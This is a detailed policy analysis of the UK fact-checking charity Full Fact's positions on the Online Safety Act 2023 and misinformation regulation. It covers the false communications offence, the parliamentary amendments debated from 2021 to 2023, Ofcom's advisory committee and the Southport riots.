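# Full Fact's positions on the UK Online Safety Act and the regulation of misinformation

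## Full Fact and what the Online Safety Act says about false information

Full Fact is a British fact-checking charity founded in 2009 and based in London. It checks claims made by politicians, public institutions, the media and social media users, asks for corrections, and lobbies for changes in the law. Since before 2021, much of that lobbying has concerned the Online Safety Act 2023, the United Kingdom's main law on what social media platforms and search engines must do about illegal and harmful material. Full Fact thinks the Act does too little about false information that hurts people. It also thinks it is dangerous for companies and ministers to get lawful speech taken down with nobody checking their decisions. Most of its detailed positions come from trying to hold both views.

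Will Moy was Full Fact's chief executive while the bill was in Parliament, and appeared as a witness at the Public Bill Committee's *Online Safety Bill* (2022) hearings in May 2022. Chris Morris has since taken over. BusinessCloud quoted him calling Meta's decision to drop its American fact checkers "a backwards step".

Meta's decisions matter to Full Fact financially as well. In written evidence to the joint committee on the draft bill in September 2021, Full Fact declared funding from Facebook and Google, two of the companies Parliament proposed to regulate. According to its *Funding* page, Full Fact's income for 2025 was £3,054,478. About £407,000 came from Meta and about £360,000 from Google and a Google-backed fund, together a quarter of the total. Most of the Meta money pays for checking posts on Meta's platforms, and Morris explained in *Full Fact responds to Meta ending support for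 US fact checkers* (2025) that the sum depends on how much checking the charity does. In October 2025, Full Fact (2025) announced that Google had ended its support, which had been worth over £1 million the year before. Tobitt reported in *Cost cuts and new donors help Full Fact weather loss of £1m* (2026) that the charity then cut 11 posts, about a quarter of its workforce.

Full Fact says that funders have no say in its editorial content or decisions. Its demands on the Act would mostly burden platforms, so there is little to support the worry that platforms have captured it. A smaller worry is self-interest, because the charity wants fact checkers to get data from platforms and would use that data itself. Full Fact seems to have noticed this problem early. When the government's 2019 White Paper raised the idea of making platforms use fact-checking services, Full Fact warned ministers in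 its response about "creating markets by regulatory fiat".

The government defines disinformation as false or manipulated information that people create and spread deliberately to deceive, whether to cause harm or for political, personal or financial gain. Misinformation is false information that people spread inadvertently, though in ordinary use the word covers both. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026), which advises the communications regulator Ofcom, summarises the two as "deceptions and mistakes", and notes that disinformation becomes misinformation when someone who believes it repeats it. A legislature would not want to ban either category outright. Full Fact pointed out in 2019 that most online dating profiles are disinformation on the government's definition, and two years later it told the joint committee that "Freedom of expression includes the freedom to be wrong."

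### How the Act works

The Act grew out of that 2019 White Paper on online harms. A draft bill followed in May 2021, and the government introduced the bill on 17 March 2022. *Full Fact Report 2022* (Tarman, 2022) called it "overdue but essential" at the time. It received Royal Assent on 26 October 2023. According to the House of Commons Library briefing *The Online Safety Act* (Woodhouse, 2026), the duties on illegal content have been in force since March 2025 and the age-assurance duties since the end of July 2025, with full implementation expected by mid-2027.

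Platforms and search engines have to assess the risk that their services expose users to illegal content, or expose children to harmful content, and then reduce that risk. Ofcom recommends ways of doing so in codes of practice. It can fine a company that fails to meet these duties up to £18 million or 10% of its annual turnover, whichever is higher, and can also ask a court to have the service blocked. Ofcom judges the company's systems and processes. As Full Fact explains in its guide to the Act, an illegal post on a platform does not by itself show that the platform has broken the law.

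Platforms must still judge individual posts, because they have to take down illegal content swiftly once they know about it. A court can convict the person who posted only on proof beyond reasonable doubt. The platform decides separately whether the post is illegal content, and it applies a lower standard. Ofcom's *Illegal Content Judgements Guidance* (2026) sets that standard at "reasonable grounds to infer" that the conduct and the state of mind are both present, with no such grounds to infer a defence. Platforms must also assess the risk of each kind of priority offence separately and act against it proactively, while their duties on the remaining offences are looser.

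### The false communications offence

The false communications offence, in section 179 of the *Online Safety Act 2023*, is the only offence in the Act aimed at falsehood itself. A person commits it by sending a message that conveys information they know to be false if, when sending it, they intend the information to cause "non-trivial psychological or physical harm" to a likely audience and they have no reasonable excuse.

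Sending is the easy part to prove, since it covers posts, letters and spoken messages sent electronically, as well as sharing or linking to somebody else's post. The platform that carries the message does not count as a sender. The audience requirement is also loose. It is met if a person would foreseeably come across the message or a later repost of it, even if the sender had no particular victim in mind. The section does not require that anyone was actually harmed.

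Almost all the difficulty in applying section 179 concerns what the sender knew and intended. If a mother believes a false post claiming that a vaccine makes women infertile and shares it with a parents' group, she commits no offence, however many of them act on it. Someone who invented the claim to sell supplements knows it is false, but he probably does not commit the offence either, because his aim is to make money. He could still be liable for fraud. The offence covers someone who knows the claim is false and intends it to harm readers who believe it. Ofcom reads the section the same way and advises platforms that even a knowingly false post meant to mislead people is not necessarily illegal.

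The offence also does not extend to Scotland or cover people who live abroad and post from abroad. Recognised news publishers cannot commit it, and neither can broadcasters acting under their licences. In 2021 Full Fact told the joint committee that it was a recognised news publisher under the draft bill, but in the same document it called the definition a loophole, because a malicious campaign could easily set up a standards code and a complaints procedure. The definition in force does at least exclude sanctioned entities and banned terrorist organisations.

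A conviction can bring a fine or a prison term. The maximum term is six months in Northern Ireland and either six months or 51 weeks in England and Wales, depending on whether another sentencing provision has come into force. Prosecutors have not used the offence much. The Free Speech Union, a campaign group that objects to the offence, cites Crown Prosecution Service figures obtained by The Telegraph that show 292 people were charged with communications offences under the new regime, 23 of them for false communications.

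Full Fact opposed this offence from the start. When the government accepted the Law Commission's proposal for it, Full Fact acknowledged in *False communication offence risks unintended damage to freedom of expression* (2022) that the offence might work in particular cases of harassment. But the charity could not see how such a vague definition would work "at internet scale", and feared that it would encourage wrongful takedowns. The part of the Act that creates the offence still does not define "non-trivial" or "reasonable excuse". Full Fact's *Parliamentary briefing* (2023) added that having to prove both knowledge and intent to a criminal standard would exclude most of the health misinformation the charity sees. Its current guide says that people who share a falsehood in good faith commit no offence, so the law does not suit claims that go viral.

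The complaints that the offence is too narrow to matter and that it threatens free speech are consistent, because courts and platforms apply different standards. In court, the narrowness protects defendants. Platforms act on reasonable inference rather than the criminal standard that the 2023 briefing considered, and they have to guess the motives of very large numbers of strangers. That lower bar somewhat weakens the complaint that the offence misses everything, and makes over-removal a more serious worry.

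In its guidance, Ofcom tells platforms to look for evidence both that the user knew the information was false and that they intended harm. It concedes that judging this from content alone "will be challenging" and gives no worked examples. The section 179 offence is also not a priority offence. A cautious platform following this guidance would probably remove very little under section 179, so on present evidence Full Fact's point about what the offence misses looks stronger than its fear of mass takedowns.

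The legal scholar Laura Higson-Bliss makes a similar criticism. The *Online Safety Act 2023* replaced parts of [older communications law]() with section 179 and a companion offence on threats, and she argues that the new provisions will not overcome many of the problems critics had found in the old ones.

### Foreign interference

The foreign interference offence comes from a different statute, the *National Security Act 2023* (section 13), and carries up to 14 years in prison. It came into force on 20 December 2023 (*Foreign interference*, 2023). The Independent Reviewer of Terrorism Legislation (2024) likened it to a three-legged stool, meaning that a prosecutor must prove all three elements.

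The offence has three elements. The first is prohibited conduct, which for online falsehoods usually means a misrepresentation. This is something a reasonable person would consider false or misleading in a way that matters to the intended effect, and that the speaker knows or intends to be so. It can include presenting true facts misleadingly or using a fake identity. The second is a link to a foreign power. The person must either intend to benefit one, or act for or on behalf of one when they know or ought to know that they are doing so. The third is that the person must intend to cause an "interference effect" or be reckless about causing one. Such effects include interfering with how people take part in a UK election or referendum, and prejudicing the safety or interests of the United Kingdom.

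The foreign interference offence does not require psychological or physical harm to an individual, so it is the only route discussed here that directly counts damage to democracy. It is also a priority offence. In 2021 Full Fact complained that the government planned to leave foreign state disinformation during elections out of the bill, so on this point the law moved towards Full Fact's position.

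The Act does not cover a domestic lie about an election unless it breaks some other law, and in practice it also misses a foreign lie that nobody can trace. Full Fact objects that the elements of the foreign interference offence are difficult to identify and hard to prove. Ofcom largely agrees. It calls the foreign power condition "by far the most difficult to infer", suggests that moderators start there because they may then not need to check the other elements, and again gives no examples. But the Act regulates platforms' systems, and Ofcom tells platforms to assume in their risk assessments that a proportion of misinformation is likely to be foreign interference. A platform therefore cannot treat the risk as zero merely because it cannot prove the case against any one account. It can look for patterns, such as many accounts posting the same thing at the same time. It is hard to say how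 much this achieves, since Ofcom thought it had too little information to recommend specific detection technology.

### Other offences and content harmful to children

A false post may break a law that has nothing to do with misinformation. Full Fact reports the government's usual example, a false claim that also stirs up racial hatred. The platform must then have grounds to infer the hatred offence, and a true statement that met the same test would be just as illegal. Fraud is different because the falsehood is part of the crime. Fraud by false representation is a priority offence, so the man using an invented vaccine scare to sell supplements might well face a greater legal risk from fraud law than from section 179. A false rumour that inflames people but doesn't meet the terms of any offence remains legal.

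The Act also requires services that children are likely to use to protect them from listed kinds of lawful material, including bullying and content that encourages suicide, self-harm, eating disorders or serious violence. The government says this covers misinformation that overlaps with one of the listed kinds, such as a post that recommends a harmful substance and makes false claims about it. The duty applies whatever the poster knew or intended. But falsity alone is not on the list, so services can lawfully show children, as well as adults, a false claim about a vaccine if it fits none of the categories.

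### Terms of service

For adults, most false content is lawful, and how it is treated depends on each company's own rules. An earlier version of the bill would have required the largest platforms to address some legal but harmful content, but the government removed that duty in late 2022. Companies now decide what to prohibit, and are expected to publish those rules in their terms of service and apply them consistently. Action against lawful false content therefore depends on showing a breach of the company's terms, and content the company chose not to prohibit is not covered.

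In its 2023 briefing, Full Fact predicted that this arrangement would lead to a "race to the bottom", with companies promising little so that they would have little to breach. It also objected that the arrangement put decisions about free expression in the hands of platforms "rather than Parliament and the independent regulator". Ofcom's guidance supports the second objection, at least as a description of the law. Platforms can ban far more than the law does, and Ofcom cannot make them carry anything. The Act does require large platforms to protect journalism and content of democratic importance, but these duties have been delayed.

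Risk assessments for adults cover only illegal content, so platforms don't have to find out or disclose how much harmful but legal health misinformation they carry. Full Fact wants the assessments extended to cover this too. This seems the easiest of its demands to defend, because a duty to measure misinformation would not require platforms to remove any posts.

### The advisory committee and media literacy

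Full Fact says the words "misinformation" and "disinformation" appear in the Act only in connection with a committee to advise Ofcom and changes to Ofcom's media literacy policy. Section 152 requires Ofcom to maintain the committee, which must publish a report within 18 months of being set up. The media literacy provisions require Ofcom to help the public establish whether online information is reliable, accurate and authentic. Full Fact says it was instrumental in getting these duties updated to cover social media and search. Ofcom published a three-year media literacy strategy in October 2024.

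The media literacy clauses apply without anyone having to prove anything about a post, and they carry no risk of a wrongful takedown. This suits Full Fact, which prefers giving people better information to deleting their posts. But the duties fall on Ofcom, and Full Fact wants the largest platforms to have their own duty to run media literacy programmes that work for their users.

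## What Full Fact asked Parliament to change, 2021 to 2023

The draft bill of May 2021 required Category 1 services to deal with lawful content that was harmful to adults. Ministers would name some kinds of "priority" harm in regulations. For other content, a platform had to judge whether it risked a significant physical or psychological impact, direct or indirect, on "an adult of ordinary sensibilities". It then had to explain in its terms of service how it would treat such content.

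False claims could fall under this duty, but nothing in the draft guaranteed that any would. In September 2021 Full Fact told the joint committee of MPs and peers examining the draft that the government had made a basic mistake by trying to define harm in the abstract, leaving Ofcom and the companies to work out what the definition covered.

Full Fact had three objections to the draft bill. First, it thought ministers would get too much power, because they could decide which lawful speech was harmful in regulations that Parliament could not amend. Full Fact thought nobody would accept such a power over newspapers, though it allowed that a time-limited version might help in an emergency. Second, the word "significant" could mean anything from "not trivial" to "having serious consequences". Full Fact expected companies to choose the reading that gave them the least work, which would leave Ofcom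 risking a legal challenge whenever it disagreed. Third, the draft counted only harm to individuals, although the government's own guidance on disinformation listed damage to community cohesion, trust in institutions and the democratic process. To cover those harms under the draft, someone would have to argue, for example, that election interference hurts individual voters psychologically.

Full Fact wanted Parliament to name specific harms in the bill, set out remedies for each, and revisit the list regularly. It argued that legislating repeatedly on a changing subject was not unusual, and pointed out that the UK had passed an immigration act every two and a half years this century. Health misinformation was its clearest candidate for the list.

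This would have dealt with the complaint about ministers, but it is less clear that it would have fixed the vagueness, because someone would still have had to decide how dangerous a false health claim must be. Full Fact answered that Ofcom could use evidence to set a separate threshold for each harm. But the health amendment it backed in 2023 used the word it had complained about, applying to content that presented "a material risk of significant harm".

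### The free-speech half of the case

The joint committee also asked whether the draft threatened freedom of expression. Full Fact replied that this was the wrong question, because companies and the government were already restricting lawful speech with no law governing how.

Full Fact's main example was 5G. In 2019 it had warned that the public could find too little official information about the safety of the new mobile networks. By April 2020 people were blaming 5G for Covid-19, harassing telecoms engineers and attacking equipment. The government then summoned the platforms and told them to remove certain 5G content. Full Fact calls this censorship-by-proxy. It said that whether the removals were proportionate "deserves debate", but did not argue that they were necessarily wrong. It wanted the government to publish its attempts to influence decisions about particular posts, accounts or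 terms of service, though publication could be delayed where national security required it.

Full Fact had some first-hand knowledge of these dealings because it belonged to the Counter-Disinformation Policy Forum, in which the Department for Digital, Culture, Media and Sport brought together platforms, academics and civil society groups. It declared its membership in its evidence. Membership probably made it a better-informed critic than most, but it also meant that Full Fact was taking part in the government's response to misinformation while complaining that the response was too closed.

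Companies also overreached without prompting. Facebook removed posts claiming that Covid-19 was man-made, including discussion of a laboratory leak, and reversed the policy in 2021 after news that the US government was evaluating the possibility. Automated filters made cruder mistakes, such as blocking posts that mentioned Plymouth Hoe, a place in Devon, and taking down a police force's warning about Covid scams. Facebook also banned its own page after mistaking it for an Australian news site.

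Full Fact therefore wanted independent testing of moderation algorithms. Will Moy, then its chief executive, argued for this before MPs on 26 May 2022, in a session transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Online Safety Bill (Third sitting)* (2022). He said that testers crash cars into walls and sit on sofas thousands of times, but nobody independent checks the software that controls what people can see and share. The comparison holds where everyone would agree on what counts as a failure, as with a crash test or the deletion of the police warning. But in early 2020, testers would have struggled to agree on the right result for a post about a laboratory leak.

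When a platform acted on a false post, Full Fact wanted it to first give readers better information from non-partisan sources, and to restrict the post only if milder measures were not enough. This followed from its view that people are free to be wrong. It also opposed the bill's exemption for news publishers on principle, arguing that if journalists needed protection from the new rules, the rules were too harsh for everyone else. Moy told the MPs that he found it "very awkward" that Full Fact would have the exemption when some of the people it checks would not.

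### The Joint Committee and the ten proposals

The Joint Committee reported on 14 December 2021 and agreed with much of what Full Fact had asked for. Full Fact (2021) welcomed its proposals to put defined harms in the bill, recognise damage to public health and election administration, and give Ofcom stronger powers to audit algorithms. It still objected that the committee had left the government free to pressure companies in private, kept special treatment for publishers, and endorsed the false communications offence.

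Tarman (2022), in *Tackling online misinformation in an open society*, the Full Fact Report for that year, turned the charity's position into ten proposals:

1. Strengthen media literacy, with a new duty on Ofcom and a strategy for measuring progress.
2. Promote good information before restricting content.
3. Make Ofcom responsible for researching the harm that misinformation does.
4. Look for "information vacuums", where people want facts and cannot find reliable ones, and fill them.
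5. Respond to information incidents openly, with Ofcom identifying them and coordinating the response.
6. Target specific deceptive behaviour in preference to content.
7. Publish the government's requests to platforms.
8. Test the algorithms that restrict or promote posts, and give accredited researchers access to data.
9. Adopt a public protocol for warning voters about threats to an election.
10. Require Category 1 services to carry a minimum supply of high-quality news.

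Full Fact puts little faith in deleting false posts because deletion does not fill information vacuums. In an early 2022 briefing, it described how pregnant women and vaccination centres had received mixed messages about Covid vaccines. In the first half of 2021, only 40% of the women offered a vaccine accepted it, and the main reason for refusing was that they were waiting for more evidence that it was safe for the baby. These figures don't measure how much of the refusal was due to false posts, but removing every such post would still have left the women without the evidence they were waiting for.

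For the sixth proposal, Tarman pointed to a Twitter prompt that asked people to read an article before sharing it but didn't stop them from posting. Twitter reported that people opened articles 40% more often after seeing the prompt. But this figure only measures how often people opened articles, and a person who opens a false article may come away more convinced by it.

The tenth proposal fits poorly with the rest. Full Fact took the idea from broadcasting, where the law already requires radio and television to include news. On a platform, somebody would have to decide which publishers count as high quality, and Full Fact had just argued that the bill defined news publishers badly.

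### The adult duty comes and goes

The government rewrote the adult duty in the bill it introduced in March 2022. It replaced the test based on an imaginary adult of ordinary sensibilities with a test of whether content posed a material risk of significant harm to an appreciable number of adults. Platforms would now need a stated policy only on the priority content that ministers would later name in regulations. The policy could be to take the content down, restrict access to it, recommend it less, or recommend it more. This reduced the legal pressure to delete content, but Full Fact's objections about ministerial power and harm to society still applied. The government also dropped the draft's new media literacy duty for Ofcom.

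Moy told the MPs in May that the bill was "not seriously trying to address misinformation". Chris Philp, the minister, suggested that clause 146 met Moy's concern because it let the Secretary of State direct Ofcom openly during a public health or security threat. Moy rejected this, according to Parallel Parliament. He said the power worked through Ofcom's weak media literacy duties and did nothing to stop companies from removing too much content. He wanted Parliament to state a preference for informing people over restricting what they see. Philp objected that legislation "has to do more than express a preference".

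By July Full Fact had drafted an amendment that went further. It would have required platforms to maintain systems for reducing the harm from misinformation, using proportionate measures and, "so far as possible", measures other than removal. This seems a fair reply to Philp, because it would have turned the preference into a duty that Ofcom could enforce. It is also the clearest statement of Full Fact's position, with both halves in consecutive subsections. The government did not adopt it.

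Full Fact briefly seemed likely to get the change it wanted on health misinformation. In June 2022 the minister rejected an amendment to add health misinformation to the bill, but two weeks later he said the government was "committed to designating some forms" of it as priority content. Full Fact welcomed this and asked for the list of those forms immediately, either in the bill or in draft regulations, so that Parliament could examine it.

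The government dropped the commitment in late 2022, when it sent the bill back to committee and removed the adult duty and the requirement to assess risks to adults. It replaced the adult duty with the duties on terms of service, and with filters that adults could use to avoid certain kinds of lawful content. The filters did not cover health misinformation. In January 2023 Full Fact said that the government had "reneged on its promise" and asked MPs to support amendments restoring the risk assessments.

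### One false claim under three versions of the law

Suppose someone who sincerely believes that a vaccine causes infertility says so to other adults on a very large platform.

Under the 2021 draft, the platform would have needed a stated policy on the vaccine claim if ministers had named health misinformation as a priority harm. Otherwise, it would have had to assess whether the post could seriously harm an ordinary adult. The harm would occur if a reader refused the vaccine and fell ill, which the draft's reference to indirect impact seems to cover. A platform looking for less work could still have argued that the risk to any one reader was too small to be significant.

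Under the 2022 bill, ministers would have decided whether to designate claims like this one, and they probably would have done so if they had kept their promise. Category 1 platforms would then have had to assess the risk from such claims and publish a policy on them, which could have been to leave them up. Other platforms would have had no such duty, however many people saw the post there.

Under the Act as passed, a platform does not have to assess the risk that vaccine claims pose to adults or have a policy on them. It is expected to enforce consistently any ban in its terms. If its terms don't mention vaccine claims, it can leave them up without breaching any duty.

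When the government removed the adult duty from the bill, it removed the requirement for platforms to find out how much of this kind of material they carried and to tell users what they would do about it. No version of the bill required platforms to delete this post.

### The free-speech case against the duty

The Free Speech Union thought the duty was dangerous anyway. Its briefing on the draft, *Safeguarding free speech in the Online Safety Bill* (2022), argued that platforms facing heavy fines would remove "vast swathes of lawful content", either on their own initiative or to satisfy politically motivated complainants. The group wanted misinformation left out of the bill because it thought no definition could be precise enough to stop political actors from using it as a weapon. It too cited the laboratory-leak theory, which it said senior British scientists with links to China had tried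 to suppress by calling it misinformation.

The briefing overstated the duty by saying that companies would be "obliged to remove" harmful lawful content. The draft required them to say how they would deal with it. But the briefing's prediction about incentives doesn't depend on that mistake. A company that expects a fine for leaving too much up, but none for taking too much down, has a reason to delete. Full Fact had similarly warned that the draft would push companies to rely even more on inadequate software.

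They disagreed about what to do about it. Facebook had suppressed the laboratory-leak claim when there was no Online Safety Act, so keeping misinformation out of the law would not have protected the people who made the claim. Full Fact could not see how speech would be safer if Parliament left "these unscrutinised powers in the hands of overseas internet companies". Twitter soon moved in the other direction when it stopped enforcing its policy on Covid misinformation in late 2022, and British users had no say in either company's decision.

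This is a good argument against the status quo but a weaker one for the adult duty as the government drafted it, which lacked the safeguards Full Fact considered essential. Without published government requests or independent tests, the duty might simply have added pressure from Ofcom to the pressure companies already faced.

The Free Speech Union proposed its own alternative, "warnings and consent", under which platforms would tell adults what harmful content they were likely to encounter and give them real control over what they saw. Apart from the treatment of misinformation, this is fairly close to Full Fact's request that platforms assess the risks to adults and explain them to users. The government adopted the user controls but not the requirement to assess risks to adults.

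### The Lords in 2023

Full Fact's allies tried again in the House of Lords with Amendment 52, on health misinformation. Its sponsors on the UK Parliament amendment paper included Baroness Merron (Labour), Baroness Bennett (Green) and Lord Bethell, a Conservative who had been a junior health minister during the pandemic. The amendment would have required Category 1 services to assess the risk from harmful false health content, adopt a policy on it, summarise the policy in their terms of service and apply it consistently. The day before the debate, Full Fact's letter *Harmful health misinformation and the Online Safety Bill* (2023) urged the government to accept the amendment. Its signatories included the British Heart Foundation, the chief scientist of the World Health Organization and the presidents of two medical royal colleges.

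Peers debated the amendment on 11 May 2023, and Parallel Parliament's *Committee (6th Day)* (2023) reproduces the Hansard record. Bethell stressed that the amendment would not require platforms to remove anything, and said that people worried about being accused of spreading misinformation would also benefit from knowing a platform's position. Lord Parkinson, the minister, rejected the amendment, saying that it was not the government's job to decide which lawful posts companies should allow and that the amendment copied provisions ministers had deliberately removed. He cited thalidomide, a drug that caused severe birth defects, as an example of why people must be able to question medical products.

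Parkinson's main reason does not really apply to the amendment, which left every decision about content to the companies. The thalidomide point is stronger, since a company required to write a health policy might write a sweeping one. But the Act lets companies do that anyway, and Parkinson told peers that platforms would have to remove anti-vaccination falsehoods that their terms prohibited.

Lord Moylan, a Conservative, put forward Full Fact's free-speech proposals in the same debate and thanked the charity for its help. Two of his amendments would have required platforms to act proportionately and consider alternatives to removing content. Another would have required the government to report to Parliament every year on its requests to platforms, with sensitive material going to the Intelligence and Security Committee instead. Parkinson replied that operational details would help "malign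 actors" and that existing transparency rules were enough. His first objection is hard to reconcile with the amendment, which already allowed ministers to withhold anything harmful to national security.

Baroness Fox, a non-affiliated peer, opposed Amendment 52 and wanted to delete the misinformation advisory committee from the bill, although Merron said that Moylan had united everyone except the minister. Fox objected that officials had treated legitimate criticism of Covid policy as misinformation, and asked what qualified fact checkers to overrule a professor of evidence-based medicine. Full Fact shared her worry about officials but had a weaker answer to her question about who decides, although under Amendment 52 the platforms would have decided, as they do now.

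Merron withdrew the amendment without a vote, so no division shows how many peers would have backed it.

### What Full Fact won and lost

Full Fact's one clear gain was on media literacy. In July 2023 the government introduced, and the Lords agreed, amendments to update Ofcom's media literacy duty under the Communications Act 2003 for the internet. Full Fact said ministers had "finally listened" to it and to concerned MPs and peers. It goes further in its current guide to the Online Safety Act, describing itself as "instrumental" in the change.

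Full Fact plainly contributed to the result, but the sources cited here do not show that the government would have refused without it. Lord Knight, who led for Labour on media literacy, thanked Full Fact "among others" in May for its help with his amendments, according to Parallel Parliament. He also credited Lord Puttnam, a retired peer who had been pressing the issue for years. The City AM article *Our media literacy push is rewarded over Online Safety Bill* attributed the result to another campaign. The government had also proposed a new duty itself in 2021 and dropped it in 2022, so the campaigners were partly recovering something it had already offered.

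Full Fact lost on health misinformation, and most of its account of how that happened is easy to confirm. The minister made the commitment, and the government abandoned it. Full Fact's claim that it "secured" the commitment is harder to check, because others were asking for the same thing. Its influence on the argument is easier to see than its influence on ministers. Baroness Healy cited the charity when she told peers that the false communications offence would miss most health misinformation, and Lord Clement-Jones read out part of its letter.

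## Ofcom's misinformation committee and the Act in force

When the government removed the duty on content harmful to adults from the bill in late 2022, it kept the committee that was meant to advise on it. The committee had been in the government's draft since May 2021, as clause 98, so Full Fact did not originate it. The draft paired the committee with powers over content harmful to adults. The Online Information Advisory Committee (2026) recalls in its first report that people expected these powers to cover various kinds of misinformation.

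Full Fact had wanted Ofcom to do more than take advice. In 2022 Tarman called for the regulator to have "a more proactive role", identifying harmful misinformation itself and dealing with it day to day.

Under section 152 of the Act, headed *Advisory committee on disinformation and misinformation*, the committee advises Ofcom on how platforms and search engines should deal with misinformation, how Ofcom should use its power to demand transparency information about it, and how Ofcom should promote media literacy to counter it. Ofcom appoints the chair and members, and must consider including experts and representatives of users and the regulated companies. The committee's first report is due within 18 months, and others must follow.

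The section does not oblige Ofcom to follow the committee's advice or give the committee any power over platforms. But it does not limit the committee to illegal content, so the committee could advise on how platforms should handle a lawful rumour about vaccines. Ofcom could do little with that advice outside its media literacy work.

### A late start under a new name

In March 2024 an Ofcom official told Parliament that its misinformation committee might not be set up until the end of the year. The following month Full Fact's *Ofcom should move now to set up its Advisory Committee* (2024) asked for it sooner, so that the committee could observe the general election then expected in the autumn. Full Fact also wanted the committee to have some say over Ofcom's research into the harms of misinformation, and to include civil society groups and people harmed by misinformation. It asked for a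 chair who did not represent any platform because it feared "regulatory capture", in which companies gain control of a body meant to serve the public.

The July election came too soon for Ofcom to have done much, even if it had acted promptly. In November Ofcom named Lord Allan of Hallam as the committee's chair. He was already a non-executive member of Ofcom's board and had earlier worked at Facebook for ten years. Because a former employee does not represent the company, his appointment complied with the wording of Full Fact's request, though perhaps not with its intent.

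Ofcom launched the committee on 28 April 2025 with five more members (Ofcom, 2025). One was Will Moy, who had left Full Fact in 2023 and now runs the Campbell Collaboration, a social science research network. The others were a behavioural scientist, a political philosopher, a former technology journalist and an adviser on online harms. Ofcom also dropped "disinformation and misinformation" from the committee's name.

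Full Fact objected the same day. It pointed out in *Disinformation and misinformation must remain the primary focus of Ofcom’s Committee* (2025) that "The football results are online information", as are cupcake recipes. It noted that the words "disinformation" and "misinformation" had fallen out of favour in Washington under the Trump administration and hoped that this was not the reason for the new name, but offered no evidence that it was. Its complaint about the terms of reference is easier to check because Ofcom published both versions, as *Advisory Committee on Disinformation and Misinformation Terms of Reference* (2024) and *Online Information Advisory Committee Terms of Reference* (2025).

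| | November 2024 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Ofcom's work on misinformation, "including but not limited to" the subjects in the Act | Only the subjects in the Act |
| Ofcom's programme on "media we trust and value" | Included | Gone |
| Kind of advice | Not specified | "Practical", based on high-quality and objective evidence |
| Work programme | No plan required | Annual plan, which Ofcom's board must approve |
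| Reports | No advance sight required | Board receives them before publication |

Full Fact was right that Ofcom had narrowed the remit, though it put too much weight on the wording. It counted nine uses of "misinformation" in the old terms and one in the new, but the new terms define the committee's job by reference to a subsection of the Act that is entirely about misinformation. The board's approval of the annual plan, which Full Fact's statement did not mention, could matter more. The committee will find it harder to spend a year on a subject Ofcom would like to avoid if it needs the board's permission.

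### What the committee has done

The committee held five meetings between May and October 2025, though its terms require only one a year. Its first advisory note, in November 2025, was about financial scams. According to MLex's *Online platforms in UK should strengthen fraud measures, advisory body says* (2025), the committee recommended that platforms supply more detailed data on financial harms and protect children and teenagers better from fraud. It also called for evaluations of the Act's fraud duties and closer coordination between Ofcom and the financial and data protection regulators.

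This was a sensible place to start, because fraud is a priority offence and Ofcom can act on what it hears. But it is quite different from the health rumours and riots that Full Fact had in mind.

The report required by section 152 came out on 13 October 2026, a couple of weeks before the deadline. The Online Information Advisory Committee says in it that it had to work out how to be useful after the law moved away from giving Ofcom "as many substantive powers in this area". It has chosen to concentrate on particular harms, such as fraud and foreign interference. It suggests that asking what Ofcom is doing about misinformation is much like asking what Ofcom is doing about people making mistakes on the internet.

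The committee takes the threat seriously. It quotes the Rycroft Review, a 2026 inquiry into foreign interference in British politics, which found that the country was already experiencing "information warfare" and that its defences were "worryingly weak". But the committee also thinks there are "perhaps even greater threats from overreacting", and that any measures able to eliminate misinformation would end the open society they were meant to protect. The government has promised a national conversation on defence, and the committee wants it to cover every kind of response to misinformation, including those that would not be Ofcom's responsibility.

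Much of this is similar to Full Fact's own views. The account of the lost powers supports its complaint that the Act does too little, and the warning about overreaction is close to what it told Parliament in 2021. Moy may have influenced this, but the whole committee is responsible for the report.

Full Fact had also wanted the committee to "hold the platforms to account" and be prepared to recommend new legislation. The committee sees its role as narrower, stressing that it has not written a general report on misinformation or on the Act and offering conclusions to parliamentarians only where its remit allows. Its comparison with ordinary mistakes also overlooks that most of them stay small, whereas the platforms' own software recommended one to strangers in the summer of 2024.

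### The Southport rumours

On 29 July 2024 an attacker killed three children in Southport, a town in north-west England. Within hours people were posting false or unfounded claims that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The police said the next day that the name was wrong, but the law on young suspects and contempt of court limited what else they could release. Riots followed across the country, and many rioters targeted mosques and migrants.

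*Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the report of an inquiry by MPs on the Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, describes how far the rumours spread. The false name appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches. False or unfounded claims about the attacker had received 155 million impressions on X by 9 August. The report also gives a "potential reach" of 1.7 billion people for the name, but this figure is much less informative because it is based on the followers of accounts and pages where the name appeared, whether or not they saw it.

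The Act's main duties were not yet in force. Suppose they had been, and a man in Leeds had reposted the name that first evening and added that the authorities were covering up for an asylum seeker.

The platform would have looked first at the priority offences. The man has not called for violence or attacks on property. Immigration status is not a protected characteristic, so hostility to asylum seekers does not by itself amount to stirring up racial hatred. Foreign interference requires a link to a foreign power, and a local man repeating a rumour does not establish one.

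That leaves the false communications offence. On the evening of 29 July the police had not yet denied the name, and the man presumably believed it. A day later, a moderator might more easily infer that someone still posting the name knew it was false, but would also need grounds to infer that the poster meant to harm readers. Police arrested one X user under section 179, but the case ended without a charge because there was not enough evidence.

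The duties to children might have applied to a version of the post that incited hatred of Muslims, though probably not to one that gave only the name. Otherwise, the post's treatment would have depended on the company's own rules.

A post telling people to burn down a hotel full of migrants, by contrast, is illegal, so the platform's duty to take it down would have applied. Baroness Jones, then the online safety minister, seems to have had such posts in mind when she told the MPs that the Act would have made a "real" and "material" difference. She said it would have let Ofcom insist that platforms take illegal posts down. That is hard to reconcile with Ofcom's description of its role, which does not include "requiring specific pieces of content to be taken down".

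Mark Bunting of Ofcom gave the MPs a more cautious answer. He confirmed that the Act was not designed for legal but harmful material such as misinformation, and said platforms would have faced "a number of questions" about their risk assessments and crisis plans. Talitha Rowland, a civil servant from the technology department, emphasised what the Act does cover. In remarks reported by Computer Weekly, she said that misinformation can be foreign interference or incitement, and that the Act covers even legal misinformation if it is harmful to children. The MPs complained of "confusion and contradiction at high levels". Distinguishing the false name from the calls for arson resolves some of the contradiction, but a minister should have made that distinction herself.

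The MPs concluded that the Act, even fully implemented, "would have made little difference to the spread of misleading content" behind the violence. Full Fact quotes this conclusion in its guide to the Act, and it looks correct for the false name. But the Act could still have made more than a little difference to the riots, because it covered the calls to violence.

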